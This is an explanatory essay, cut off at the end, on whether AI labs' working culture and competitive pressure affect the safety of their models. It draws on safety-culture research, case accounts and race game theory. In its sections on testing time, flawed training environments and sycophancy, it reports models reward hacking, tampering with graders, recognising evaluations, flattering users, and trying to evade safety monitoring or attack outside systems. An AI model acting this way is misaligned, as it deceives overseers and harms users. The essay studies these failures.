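# How organisational culture and competitive pressure affect the safety of the AI systems a lab produces

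## What is being claimed, and what do the terms mean?

Frontier labs are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many researchers believe that working conditions at a lab, including deadlines, management and competition, affect how safe its models are. The strong form of this claim is that a cooperative climate produces safer systems. If two labs have the same talent and money, the one where people trust each other, share what they find and do not feel pressured by rivals should build safer AI. The weak form is only that haste and fear of speaking up let through defects that someone had noticed, or would have noticed with more time.

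Evidence for one claim may not support the other. We can establish the weak claim by finding a fault, a person who saw it or could have seen it, and a reason that person kept quiet or ran out of time. To establish the strong claim, we would have to compare the safety of models from labs with better and worse climates, and have grounds for thinking that climate made the difference rather than skill or money. Someone can accept the weak claim and reject the strong one. A friendly, unhurried lab may build an unsafe system because nobody yet knows how to build a safe one. A rushed lab may also catch more faults because its customers would otherwise leave.

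### How a lab makes a model, and what "safe" means

In pretraining, the first stage, engineers collect a very large amount of text, code and images and train a neural network to predict what comes next in it. This training adjusts billions of numerical settings over weeks or months. The resulting base model can plausibly continue almost any text, but it has no consistent way of treating a user or a task.

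In post-training, staff give the model examples of good answers, have people or other models grade its attempts, and set it tasks that a program can mark. This strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score, including reward hacking, where a model earns the score in a way its designers did not intend. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) also recounts how OpenAI researchers, while cleaning up some code, accidentally flipped the sign of the reward for a model they meant to train to give uplifting replies. The model produced hateful and sexually explicit text overnight, and nobody halted the run. This mistake required neither competitive pressure nor frightened staff, but a lab's culture affects how soon someone catches such errors.

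Next the lab runs evaluations, which test what the model can do, such as help with a computer break-in, or tends to do, such as mislead its user. Some testers form a red team and play the attacker. The lab then releases the model, often gradually, with filters and monitoring around it. Many labs have a safety framework, a published policy on which safeguards they need before they train or release more capable models. A person still has to decide whether a given test result satisfies that policy. These steps overlap, since a lab may use a model internally before customers see it and may go back to post-training afterwards.

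A safe model behaves as its developers and users intend (alignment), resists people who want to misuse it, and stays under human control, so that people can correct it, stop it and choose what to hand over to it. A model can have one of these properties without the others. For example, it may follow instructions so faithfully that it helps criminals, or refuse every criminal but still cheat on its own tests.

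Hendrycks and colleagues point out that when a lab tunes a model to users' preferences, the model becomes less prone to toxic language but also more capable, because users like clever assistants. Its safety score improves while its potential for harm grows. They therefore want developers to measure safety relative to capability. Without that adjustment, a comparison between labs might make a weak lab's model look safe merely because it cannot do much.

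The other complication is that the model may be the wrong thing to look at. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, argues from the engineering field of system safety that safety depends on the whole arrangement of software, people and institutions, and that no design choice in the model alone can secure it. He cites the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. US crash investigators named the test driver's distraction by a phone as the probable cause, but they also listed poor risk assessment and poor oversight of drivers at Uber, and traced these to the company's "inadequate safety culture". On Dobbe's view, a lab's decisions about access and monitoring are as much a part of safety as its training is. His argument is persuasive about harm, but it leaves open the narrower, strong claim that culture changes the model itself.

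### Safety culture, safety climate and psychological safety

The phrase "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, a panel of experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used it in their first report on the accident, but did not define it precisely. The panel defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that safety issues get, as an overriding priority, "the attention warranted by their significance". More plainly, safety culture is the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats danger when no rule covers the situation.

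The panel thought good procedures were not enough if people carried them out mechanically. It divided safety culture into a framework, which managers must provide, and the response of staff to it. In the panel's view, managers should let safety override production schedules where necessary, provide enough experienced staff to work without undue haste, base rewards on more than output, and avoid sanctions that drive people to conceal errors. Staff should ask what could go wrong before they begin, and stop and think when something unexpected happens. The panel expected managers to insist that they already did all of this, so it recommended looking for tangible signs of these attitudes, such as whether workers follow a procedure when a quicker method is available. Anyone judging a frontier lab by its public commitments has the same difficulty telling claims from practice.

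The diagnosis behind the term was partly wrong. Soviet experts had told the panel in 1986 that the operators were almost entirely to blame. They had not revealed a fault in the reactor's control rods, which in some conditions could increase its power when inserted to shut it down. When this came out, the panel revised its account in a second IAEA report, put more weight on the design, and accepted that some of the operators' alleged violations had not broken any rule. It still considered the safety culture deficient, and extended that criticism to the people who designed, built and regulated the plant.

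That history is a reason for caution in applying the concept to AI, because investigators can easily blame an accident on poor culture and miss a technical flaw. But the revised account also makes the concept more relevant to a frontier lab, whose staff have more in common with the reactor's designers than with the operators on duty that night.

Safety climate is an older and narrower term. It means what staff say, usually in a survey, about how much safety counts where they work. The organisational researcher Dov Zohar introduced it in 1980, and the central matter, as *Safety Doesn’t Happen by Accident* has it, is how workers rank safety against other goals such as productivity, which they infer from what their employer rewards. Li, Goerlandt and colleagues (2022), in *Conceptualizing the Contextual Dynamics of Safety Climate and Safety Culture Research*, found 1,135 journal papers up to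 2018 with one of the two terms in the title, and no agreement on how they relate. Some scholars treat climate as a part of culture. Others think that senior managers create the culture and that a climate then appears within it. For present purposes the difference in measurement matters most: a questionnaire can capture climate directly, whereas an observer has to infer culture from conduct. Staff may sincerely report that safety comes first at a lab where nothing has yet put that to the test. (The "cooperative climate" of the strong claim is the everyday word and covers much more than a survey score.)

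Psychological safety is the shared belief that one can report a problem or disagree without being punished. Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, defined it as a team's belief that it is "safe for interpersonal risk taking" and studied it in 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Teams with more psychological safety showed more learning behaviour, which accounted for the link between psychological safety and better performance. A team's confidence in its own ability did not predict learning once Edmondson controlled for psychological safety. The study measured learning and performance, not accidents or defective products, so it supports only one link in the weak claim. A later paper, *How Safety Climate Impacts Safety Voice*, proposes that a good safety climate increases psychological safety, which leads workers to speak up.

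Psychological safety is different from friendliness, though the two are easily confused. Psych Safety's summary of Edmondson's paper, *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, distinguishes it from permissiveness and from group cohesiveness, which can suppress disagreement to the point of groupthink. This is a difficulty for the strong claim, because a lab could be warm, loyal and cooperative, and for that reason be a bad place to report that the new model has a serious fault.

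### Culture, rivalry and secrecy

Culture inside an AI lab, rivalry between labs, and secrecy can each exist without the other two, though people often conflate them. Rivalry affects a lab through competitive pressure, which is what the lab expects to lose if a rival gets ahead while the lab takes more care. Secrecy means withholding information from outsiders or from other teams.

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 is the usual example of an accident caused by bad culture alone. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the space race with the Soviet Union had largely died down by then, and they blame a culture that put the pace of launches ahead of evidence of a possibly fatal flaw. The case separates culture from rivalry but not from haste, because NASA had a schedule to keep even without a rival. The same is true of Chernobyl, which Hendrycks and colleagues also offer as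 an accident without competitive pressure. The IAEA's panel listed "pressures for production" among the problems that the Soviet regulator had failed to counter.

Commercial aviation comes close to being an example of rivalry without secrecy or a weak culture. Airlines and manufacturers compete hard, but Dobbe describes the industry as long known for its safety culture and says that information-sharing programmes have helped improve safety. His exception is Boeing, which he says bypassed certain checks on the 737 MAX under competitive pressure before two of the aircraft crashed. Openness between rivals does not necessarily make them more careful. In the mathematical model in *Racing to the precipice*, the danger rises as teams learn more about each other.

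Secrecy can arise without competition. Soviet officials had no rival reactor company when they left the control rods out of their 1986 account of the Chernobyl accident. A lab may also keep research secret out of caution. Hendrycks and colleagues want labs to have internal boards that review research before publication and withhold whatever would be dangerous in the wrong hands. A conscientious lab would have the same reason to withhold it even if it had no competitors.

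### Where the claim came from

Early versions of the claim were about rivalry. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what happens if several projects are close to building a very powerful AI and the first to succeed takes most of the benefit. Each project has a reason to give up some safety for a better chance of winning, so all of them end up less safe. He thought collaboration would increase safety and slow progress, giving people time to respond. He also expected it to reduce damage from conflict, spread safety ideas and divide the gains more fairly. He suggested that an international project might have to work in almost complete isolation, so he did not equate collaboration with openness.

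Bostrom supported this with reasoning and a simple model, but no observations of actual AI developers. *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading-group guide to his discussion, contains two corrections. First, if precautions had only downsides for a team, no team would take any, with or without a race. But the winner also has to live with the results, so racing should often produce less safety than people want, rather than none. Second, the policy researcher Miles Brundage doubted that safety and capability trade off against each other as the model assumes. Customers might reward careful companies, and systems that work closely with people might need to be safe to be useful. If he is right, competition could improve safety, and the strong claim would lose its main argument about rivalry.

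In early January 2017, AI researchers and others met at Asilomar in California (CSER, 2017) and produced the 23 *Asilomar AI Principles* (Future of Life Institute, 2017). The fourth calls for a culture of cooperation, trust and transparency among researchers and developers, and the fifth is that "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." About 1,200 AI and robotics researchers signed, which shows only that the idea had become respectable. The principles came with no evidence that such a culture makes systems safer.

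Researchers had meanwhile begun to look inside the lab. Baum (2017), in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, distinguished extrinsic measures, which constrain or pay developers to choose beneficial designs, from intrinsic measures, which make them want to. He thought most earlier work had neglected intrinsic measures, such as social norms among developers and messages from people they respect. He also argued that people's motives can determine whether a rule works. For example, people obey laws about cleaning up after dogs with hardly any enforcement, while a ban on flag burning might lead to more of it. Baum drew his evidence from other fields because there was little research on AI developers. His paper gives a reason to expect norms to matter in a lab, but it does not measure whether they do.

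Hendrycks and colleagues then treated organisational risk as a separate category from the risks of an AI race. They argued that accidents would happen even without competition, and that a strong safety culture, outside audits and several layers of defence would make catastrophe less likely. They supported this with historical disasters and with research on organisations that run hazardous technology reliably, though they said those organisations' practices were not a panacea. Because they chose the historical cases for being disasters, the cases don't show how many organisations with equally bad habits avoided one. Their most detailed example of a weak safety culture at an AI company is fictional. In it, a chief risk officer warns that the next model could help hackers, hears from colleagues that competitors do much less about safety, reluctantly signs off, and later resigns under an agreement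 not to criticise the company.

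## By what steps could a lab's working climate change the model it builds?

In the fictional company that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, pressure on the risk officer affects whether a dangerous model is released, but it doesn't change the model. The strong claim, that a lab's climate changes the model itself, needs a further step. The climate can change a model only through the data and tasks staff train it on, the tests they run, and the faults they repair or leave.

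Safety engineers draw this kind of process as a loop in which a controller acts on something and gets feedback on how it responded. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapt this method to AI in *From Silos to Systems*. They look for missing feedback and for controllers with a wrong picture of what they control. Their cases were a sepsis warning system, an insulin injector and image generators, but the idea also applies to a frontier lab, where staff act on the model by training it and get feedback from test results and colleagues' doubts. Haste or fear could impair either the training or the feedback.

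### A formula for an unsafe release

Let d be the chance that a model has a serious defect, m the chance that the lab's tests miss it, and r the chance that the lab releases the model despite knowing. A defective model can get out in two ways. Either the tests miss the defect (m), or they find it (1 − m) and the lab releases the model anyway (r). So:

chance of an unsafe release = d × [m + (1 − m) × r]

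All the numbers below are invented.

| Imaginary lab | d | m | r | Chance of an unsafe release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 7.2% |
| Hurried | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 21.6% |
| Hurried, but tests as well as the careful lab | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 13.2% |
| Hurried, but as strict about known defects as the careful lab | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 18.6% |
| Careful, but building something much harder to make safe | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 21.6% |

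With these numbers, the hurried lab is three times as likely to release an unsafe model, although both labs' models are equally likely to be defective before testing. Being strict about known defects helps the hurried lab only a little, because its tests miss most defects. In the last row, the careful lab's models are three times as likely to be defective as the hurried lab's, so it is just as likely to release an unsafe one despite its better habits.

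Climate can also change d. If haste in training raised the hurried lab's d from 0.3 to 0.45, its risk would go from 21.6% to 32.4%. This is the part that matters most for the strong claim, since m and r describe how well a lab filters its models and d describes what reaches the filter. (The division is not perfectly clean, because a lab that finds a defect may go back and train it away.)

The formula leaves out harm before release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that a capable misaligned model will do damage during training or internal tests. The formula would not count OpenAI's 2026 break-in, which happened during testing.

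### Time left for testing

Less time should mean a higher m. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days with a model, down from weeks. They also said they often share one connection with other testers and hit its usage limits before they can run a large test.

Haste can also make the tests less trustworthy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on the integrity of evaluations under time pressure. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* recounts that staff who were short of time used the model to debug the software that was evaluating it. Anthropic acknowledged the risk. A model with a hidden flaw might introduce an error that conceals the flaw, or fail to notice a mistake of a kind it makes itself. The episode is evidence that staff took a shortcut under time pressure, but not that a defect got through as a result. Anthropic also describes this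 model's safety evaluation as its most comprehensive so far, which suggests that more extensive testing doesn't prevent time pressure.

More testing time would not fix everything. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation organisation METR, told Axios that models increasingly cheat on tests and learn to recognise when someone is evaluating them. In 2026, after its models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic concluded that its pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious, because nobody had thought to test that combination of circumstances. An extra month of the same tests would probably not have helped. Some of m comes from not knowing what to look for, and a better climate reduces that part only if it gets people to imagine more ways a model could fail.

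### Which work earns praise and promotion

In September 2026 the AI safety group Palisade Research gathered testimonies from lab staff, who say that labs celebrate the people who build models more than the people who urge caution. Uneasy staff have more reason than contented ones to give such testimony. Their accounts are good evidence of how the work feels to them, but figures on pay and promotion would be better evidence of what labs reward.

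CNBC interviewed more than a dozen AI professionals for NBC Los Angeles' *AI research takes a backseat to profits*. Some former employees of the big companies said that new products now came ahead of research and safety checks. The article also quotes a February 2025 memo in which Google co-founder Sergey Brin urged AI staff to "turbocharge" their work and stop "building nanny products".

Prestige could affect the model by influencing what people choose to build and measure. If a new feature brings more credit than a new test, a lab will have more features and fewer tests, and m will rise without anyone deciding to be careless. OpenAI may be an example. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that the company began tracking how often people used ChatGPT in early 2023,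 which was controversial among staff who had cared more about whether a demonstration impressed people. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure. OpenAI still had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Nobody has shown that OpenAI lacked the test because such work earned too little credit.

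Managers can push priorities the other way. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy that spring, and pausing most new features. The engineers could return to their old work only after meeting strict criteria. This is the company's own account, but setting aside product work is better evidence of priorities than a statement of values.

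### Whether doubts reach the person who decides

Some labs have a formal process for raising doubts. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's specialist teams wrote a report on dangerous capabilities and a separate team criticised it. Both documents went to the chief executive and the officer in charge of the company's safety framework, who decided which protections the model needed. A process like this brings doubts to the people who make the decision, but it cannot determine how seriously they take those doubts.

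OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, is the best-documented case of a doubt being overruled. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that it had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so such ratings can reward sycophancy. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check during reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards high-scoring answers.

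OpenAI then reviewed the new version. Its automated evaluations looked good, though none of those required for launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with other users', people seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talked with the model at length thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but by OpenAI's account they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The company had to weigh a few people's impressions against good numbers, and it decided to launch the update.

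The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the longer account it described the launch as "the wrong call" and promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the user metrics look good.

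The user test was a poor check for this fault because OpenAI had trained the model partly on what users liked, then tested it partly by asking whether users liked it. A model that had learned to please people would do well in both training and testing. The expert testers were the only independent source of feedback, and they could not quantify what bothered them.

Employees remember sharper doubts than OpenAI's account suggests. Three of them told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy. If so, staff had identified the problem before launch. In the formula, OpenAI's account puts the failure mostly under m, because the tests missed the fault and the testers had only a vague unease, while the employees' account puts more of it under r.

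OpenAI mentions no rival or deadline in its account. It describes a choice between two kinds of evidence, and a lab with no competitors could have made the same mistake. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add a commercial motive. Four employees said that users of the new version were more likely to come back daily, and the company was competing directly with Google. It is plausible that rivalry helped make the return rate so important, but this does not show that anyone launched the update to beat a competitor. The plainest statement about rivalry came in October 2025, when the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". Turley added that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. His message connects competitive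 pressure to how a chatbot should behave, but it cannot explain a decision made six months earlier, in April.

OpenAI's choice of which version to restore is less well known but a better example of r. The restored version, from late March, was also too flattering, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had more or less admitted in a public post about "the last couple of" updates. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. Customers' complaints had led OpenAI to remove the worst version within days, which is a point in favour of market pressure, but hundreds of millions of people went on using a model with a milder form of the same known fault.

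By late 2026, some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic doubted that their leaders understood the danger. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed...* summarises an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, in which employees said that executives were out of touch with the risks and might put profit first. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn...*, OpenAI replied that it had new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us". The employees' fears and the companies' replies both concern future decisions.

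### Whether flawed training tasks are repaired

This route leads most directly to d. Labs now do much of their training in environments, which are simulated workplaces, such as a code repository or a copy of a spreadsheet program, with tasks for the model and usually a program that marks its attempts. If the model can pass by tampering with the marking program, it learns reward hacking.

Such tasks are hard to build well and quickly. Barber and Denain asked 18 people at labs and at companies that sell environments what makes a good one, and they consistently put resistance to reward hacking first. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to check for it. Another said the main bottleneck was keeping up quality while producing more.

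Anthropic gives an unusually detailed account of falling behind in vetting its training environments. In February 2026 its staff noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. They took this as a sign of reward hacking, discarded three days of training and changed the environments. By spring the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month, found problems in more than 10%, and put those back only after repairing them. The problems ranged from reward hacking to tasks that did not work. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in training for longer.

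So hurried production let flaws in, and staff removed many of them during a pause. Anthropic does not say that a rival caused the hurry, and its own account is the only evidence of the repairs. It also tested what happens when the flaws stay, by training a large model on 80 real environments that its researchers knew a model could cheat in. In simulations, this model attacked outside computer systems, tampered with its own reward and tried to get around safety monitoring. Earlier and publicly released models did not misbehave to the same degree. The test is extreme because a lab would normally mix such bad tasks with good ones. It shows that these tasks can make a model dangerous, but not how much damage a few of them would do.

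Other experiments suggest a narrower effect. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* trained two openly available models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on coding tasks they could cheat on. Both learned to cheat and then cheated on unfamiliar tasks too, and one often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. Neither misbehaved much where there was no reward to seek. An appendix to OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that models that had learned to reward hack scored 0% on the main test of misalignment, but they became more deceptive, and one became more willing to sabotage oversight.

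Anthropic suspects that leftover flaws contributed to its models' break-ins but says they were not the sole cause. It searched its models' training for the source of one fault, a habit of explaining away evidence that a target was real, and found no single cause. So a lab could fix every bad training task it knows of and still have a model with this fault.

### Who joins and who leaves

A lab's climate also affects whether it has people who will notice a problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI hired thousands of people after ChatGPT's success, many of them from companies that try to keep users looking at a screen. In 2020, before that growth, Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher there, tested how the company's language model handled questions about suicidal thoughts and eating disorders, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She later said that some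 of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". A company that loses people with this kind of knowledge may not learn of such risks again until its customers encounter them.

Several researchers have left AI labs over safety. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) covered a group of departures in February 2026, including that of an OpenAI researcher who cited ethical concerns. In September, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after three years of research on training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused AI companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026). PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he also said the two labs cared more about beating each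 other and their global competitors than about safety. Joe Benton, another researcher who had recently left Anthropic, said in Cyprus Mail's *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (2026) that if development continued like this, people would not see problems fast enough to fix them.

If the most worried people leave, the remaining staff will on average be less worried, and the next person to raise a doubt will have fewer supporters. Both m and r could rise, which might make more people want to leave. This is a reasonable inference, but none of these reports connects a departure to a particular defect in a model. Departures can also have the opposite effect, because a researcher who leaves may take their caution to another lab, and a public resignation may achieve more than a private objection. The heads of five rival AI companies called for slower development in the same ten days as Coxon's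 resignation, though other alarming news came out in those days too.

### Does a hostile workplace make a hostile machine?

People sometimes put the strong claim more intuitively, saying that a lab full of fear and aggression will produce a fearful or aggressive AI, much as a harsh home may affect a child. Because a model isn't directly exposed to life in the lab as a child is to life at home, the comparison holds only if something carries the trait from the staff into the training.

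A lab's working climate could affect its model through the text used in training. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that training on documents written by a language model, in the style of ordinary web pages, had improved a model's alignment, and that the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Hostile documents might have the opposite effect. Anthropic's description of Claude Opus 4.6 lists data generated inside the company among the training material, so a lab's own text can get into its model. That data may not include staff messages, though, and a lab's internal text would be a tiny share of all the training data.

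A lab's working climate could also affect the model through the people who grade some of its answers in post-training. If raters admired ruthlessness, the model might learn it. But many raters are not lab employees. Anthropic hires crowd workers for this through outside firms, and its working climate would reach them mainly through the instructions they get.

The best evidence is for the rewards in training tasks. The model that Anthropic trained on 80 flawed environments did harmful things to get a high score, but *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, a fuller report on the same experiment, describes it as remaining aligned in evaluations with no clear grader. The model had learned to chase rewards because of the tasks the researchers chose, which does not point to hostility inherited from the lab. An unpleasant lab might therefore train a well-behaved model if its tasks are sound, and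 a kind lab might train one that cheats if it never fixes its flawed tasks.

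## What do mathematical models of an AI race predict?

A lab that skimps on tests or leaves flawed training tasks in place usually has some reason to hurry, and an obvious possibility is fear of a rival. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is a way to work out when that fear would lead a sensible lab to cut safety, even if it would prefer that no lab did.

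Race models contain no data about AI companies. They show what would happen if labs were in a certain situation and pursued their own interests, and only experiments can test whether people behave that way. They also treat each lab as a single decision-maker without staff or managers. They combine defects, missed tests and decisions to release systems known to be unsafe into one number, the level of safety the lab chooses. The models are therefore relevant to competitive pressure but not to culture.

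### A race between two teams

The best-known model is in *Racing to the precipice*, which Bostrom wrote with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman in 2013. In the model, several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down.

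The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's precautions affect this probability. A disaster is worth 0 to every team, while a success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, and one with e = 1 considers a rival's success no better than a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, they know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by L. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by going below s − L. It has two options:

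- Overtake. It wins with safety just under s − L, which is also its expected payoff.
- Stay behind. The leader wins and succeeds with probability s, so the follower expects (1 − e) × s.

The follower stays behind as long as s − L ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ L/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses L/e, or 1 if L/e is more than 1. The paper has the same result, without the intermediate steps. With a lead of 0.2 it gives:

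| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

At e = 0.5, the leader can't raise its safety above s = 0.4 without giving the follower a reason to overtake. If the leader chose s = 0.6, for example, the follower could win with safety just under 0.4, for a payoff of almost 0.4, whereas staying behind would bring only 0.3. At s = 0.4, both options are worth 0.2, so the follower gains nothing by overtaking. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice.

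The follower never wins this race, but its closeness alone makes the leader take risks, even though a disaster would wipe out the leader's winnings too.

*Racing to the precipice* sums up the effect of enmity as "Friendly teams make friendly AIs", and recommends building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. "Friendly" has a narrow meaning in the model, where enmity (e) measures how much a team loses when someone else succeeds. Researchers at two labs may like and trust each other, but e is high if each company would be ruined by the other's success. A lab with unhappy staff and a guaranteed share of its rival's profits would have a low e.

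### More teams and more information

In the full model, each team draws its capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Capability mostly decides the race when μ is large, but when μ is small the teams are nearly equal and whoever takes more risk wins. As μ approaches 0, the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions.

If all teams know each other's capabilities, adding teams reduces safety by shrinking the leader's average lead. The average gap between the best and second-best of n teams is μ/(n + 1), so with μ = 1 it falls from a third for two teams to a sixth for five.

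If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth e × s to it. But it would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases the cut adds x to the risk without any benefit. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), again up to a maximum of 1.

The paper also covers teams that know only their own capability. Putting μ = 1 into its formulas gives these chances of disaster:

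| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Extra teams raise the risk in every column of the table. But in a case the table doesn't cover, where teams know only their own capability and μ is large, extra teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

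In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own. Such a team must choose one level of safety for every possible race, including those where it is so far ahead or behind that cutting safety would gain it nothing. A team that knows the race is close can cut safety when that is most likely to decide the result. More information doesn't always increase the risk, though. At an enmity of e = 0.5, the risk is higher when teams know only their own capability than when they know everyone's. When capability matters more and enmity is at its maximum (μ = 2, e = 1, two teams), the order reverses, with a risk of 33% when teams know only their own capability and 42% when they know everyone's.

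The result applies to information about how capable the teams are, so it is no argument against sharing safety methods or information about accidents and faults that a lab has found. *Racing to the precipice* also concedes that keeping progress secret could reduce trust and so make agreements harder to reach.

### What changes when rivals can respond

Each team in that model chooses once, whereas in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) two firms can change speed at any time and react to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate g, which is slower than the firms' top speed. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits, and this risk can grow with the size of the gap. A firm's profit grows with its own capability, at rate α, and shrinks with its rival's, at rate β. Racing means going at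 full speed, and pacing means keeping level with safety knowledge.

The result depends on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh measure this danger with an "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as valuable as it is under the actual, changing rate.

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
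- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is still an equilibrium and unconditional racing isn't.

A larger danger makes restraint easier because each firm knows that its rival would also lose from a disaster. Faster safety progress helps too. But firms have to start pacing themselves before capability gets far ahead of safety. After that, the leader keeps racing because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

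In the middle range, both firms would rather pace, but neither can bring it about alone. In an example with g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the effective hazard is 0.9, which falls between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. If a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival races regardless, it earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races immediately. The difference is tiny, but a profit-maximising firm would still race. If the rival would also slow down once it had caught up, the leader would do better to slow down.

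In this model, secrecy can make pacing harder to sustain. If a firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, when the rival deploys a model, the rival can secretly speed up and build a lead before the firm reacts. A longer delay allows a larger lead. In part of the middle range of hazard, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough. The delay makes no difference at the extremes, because firms can't sustain pacing when the hazard is low and can sustain it with any delay when the hazard is high. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by letting an outside evaluator track their internal progress.

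This is consistent with *Racing to the precipice*, in which each team makes a single choice after learning how close its rivals are. A team can use that information to decide how much safety to cut, but not to enforce a deal. Firms that move repeatedly can use it to detect a rival breaking the deal. Frontier labs release models every few months and keep revising their plans, which is closer to the repeated game. A final sprint to a system that decided the race would be closer to the single choice, because a rival would have no time to respond.

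### Copying whoever does best

Firms may not calculate equilibria, and *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) assumes instead that developers copy others who are doing well. Developers compete in races of many steps, using one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or safe at first and then copying the rival's last move. Safe developers give up some of their payoff and move at speed 1. Unsafe developers move at a higher speed, v, but have a probability p of a setback that destroys all their winnings.

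If the finish is near and the prize is huge, earnings along the way hardly matter. Two unsafe developers reach and share the prize v times as fast as two safe ones, but they keep it only with probability 1 − p. Developers as a group are therefore better off being safe if 1 > v(1 − p), or equivalently p > 1 − 1/v.

Safe behaviour, however, spreads only if developers expect to gain more from it than from unsafe behaviour. Suppose a developer is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival. A safe developer gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, while an unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one. On average, the unsafe developer wins three times as much, v times as fast, but has only a 1 − p chance of keeping it. Safety therefore spreads only if 1 > 3v(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/(3v).

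If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the cutoffs are 33% and 78%:
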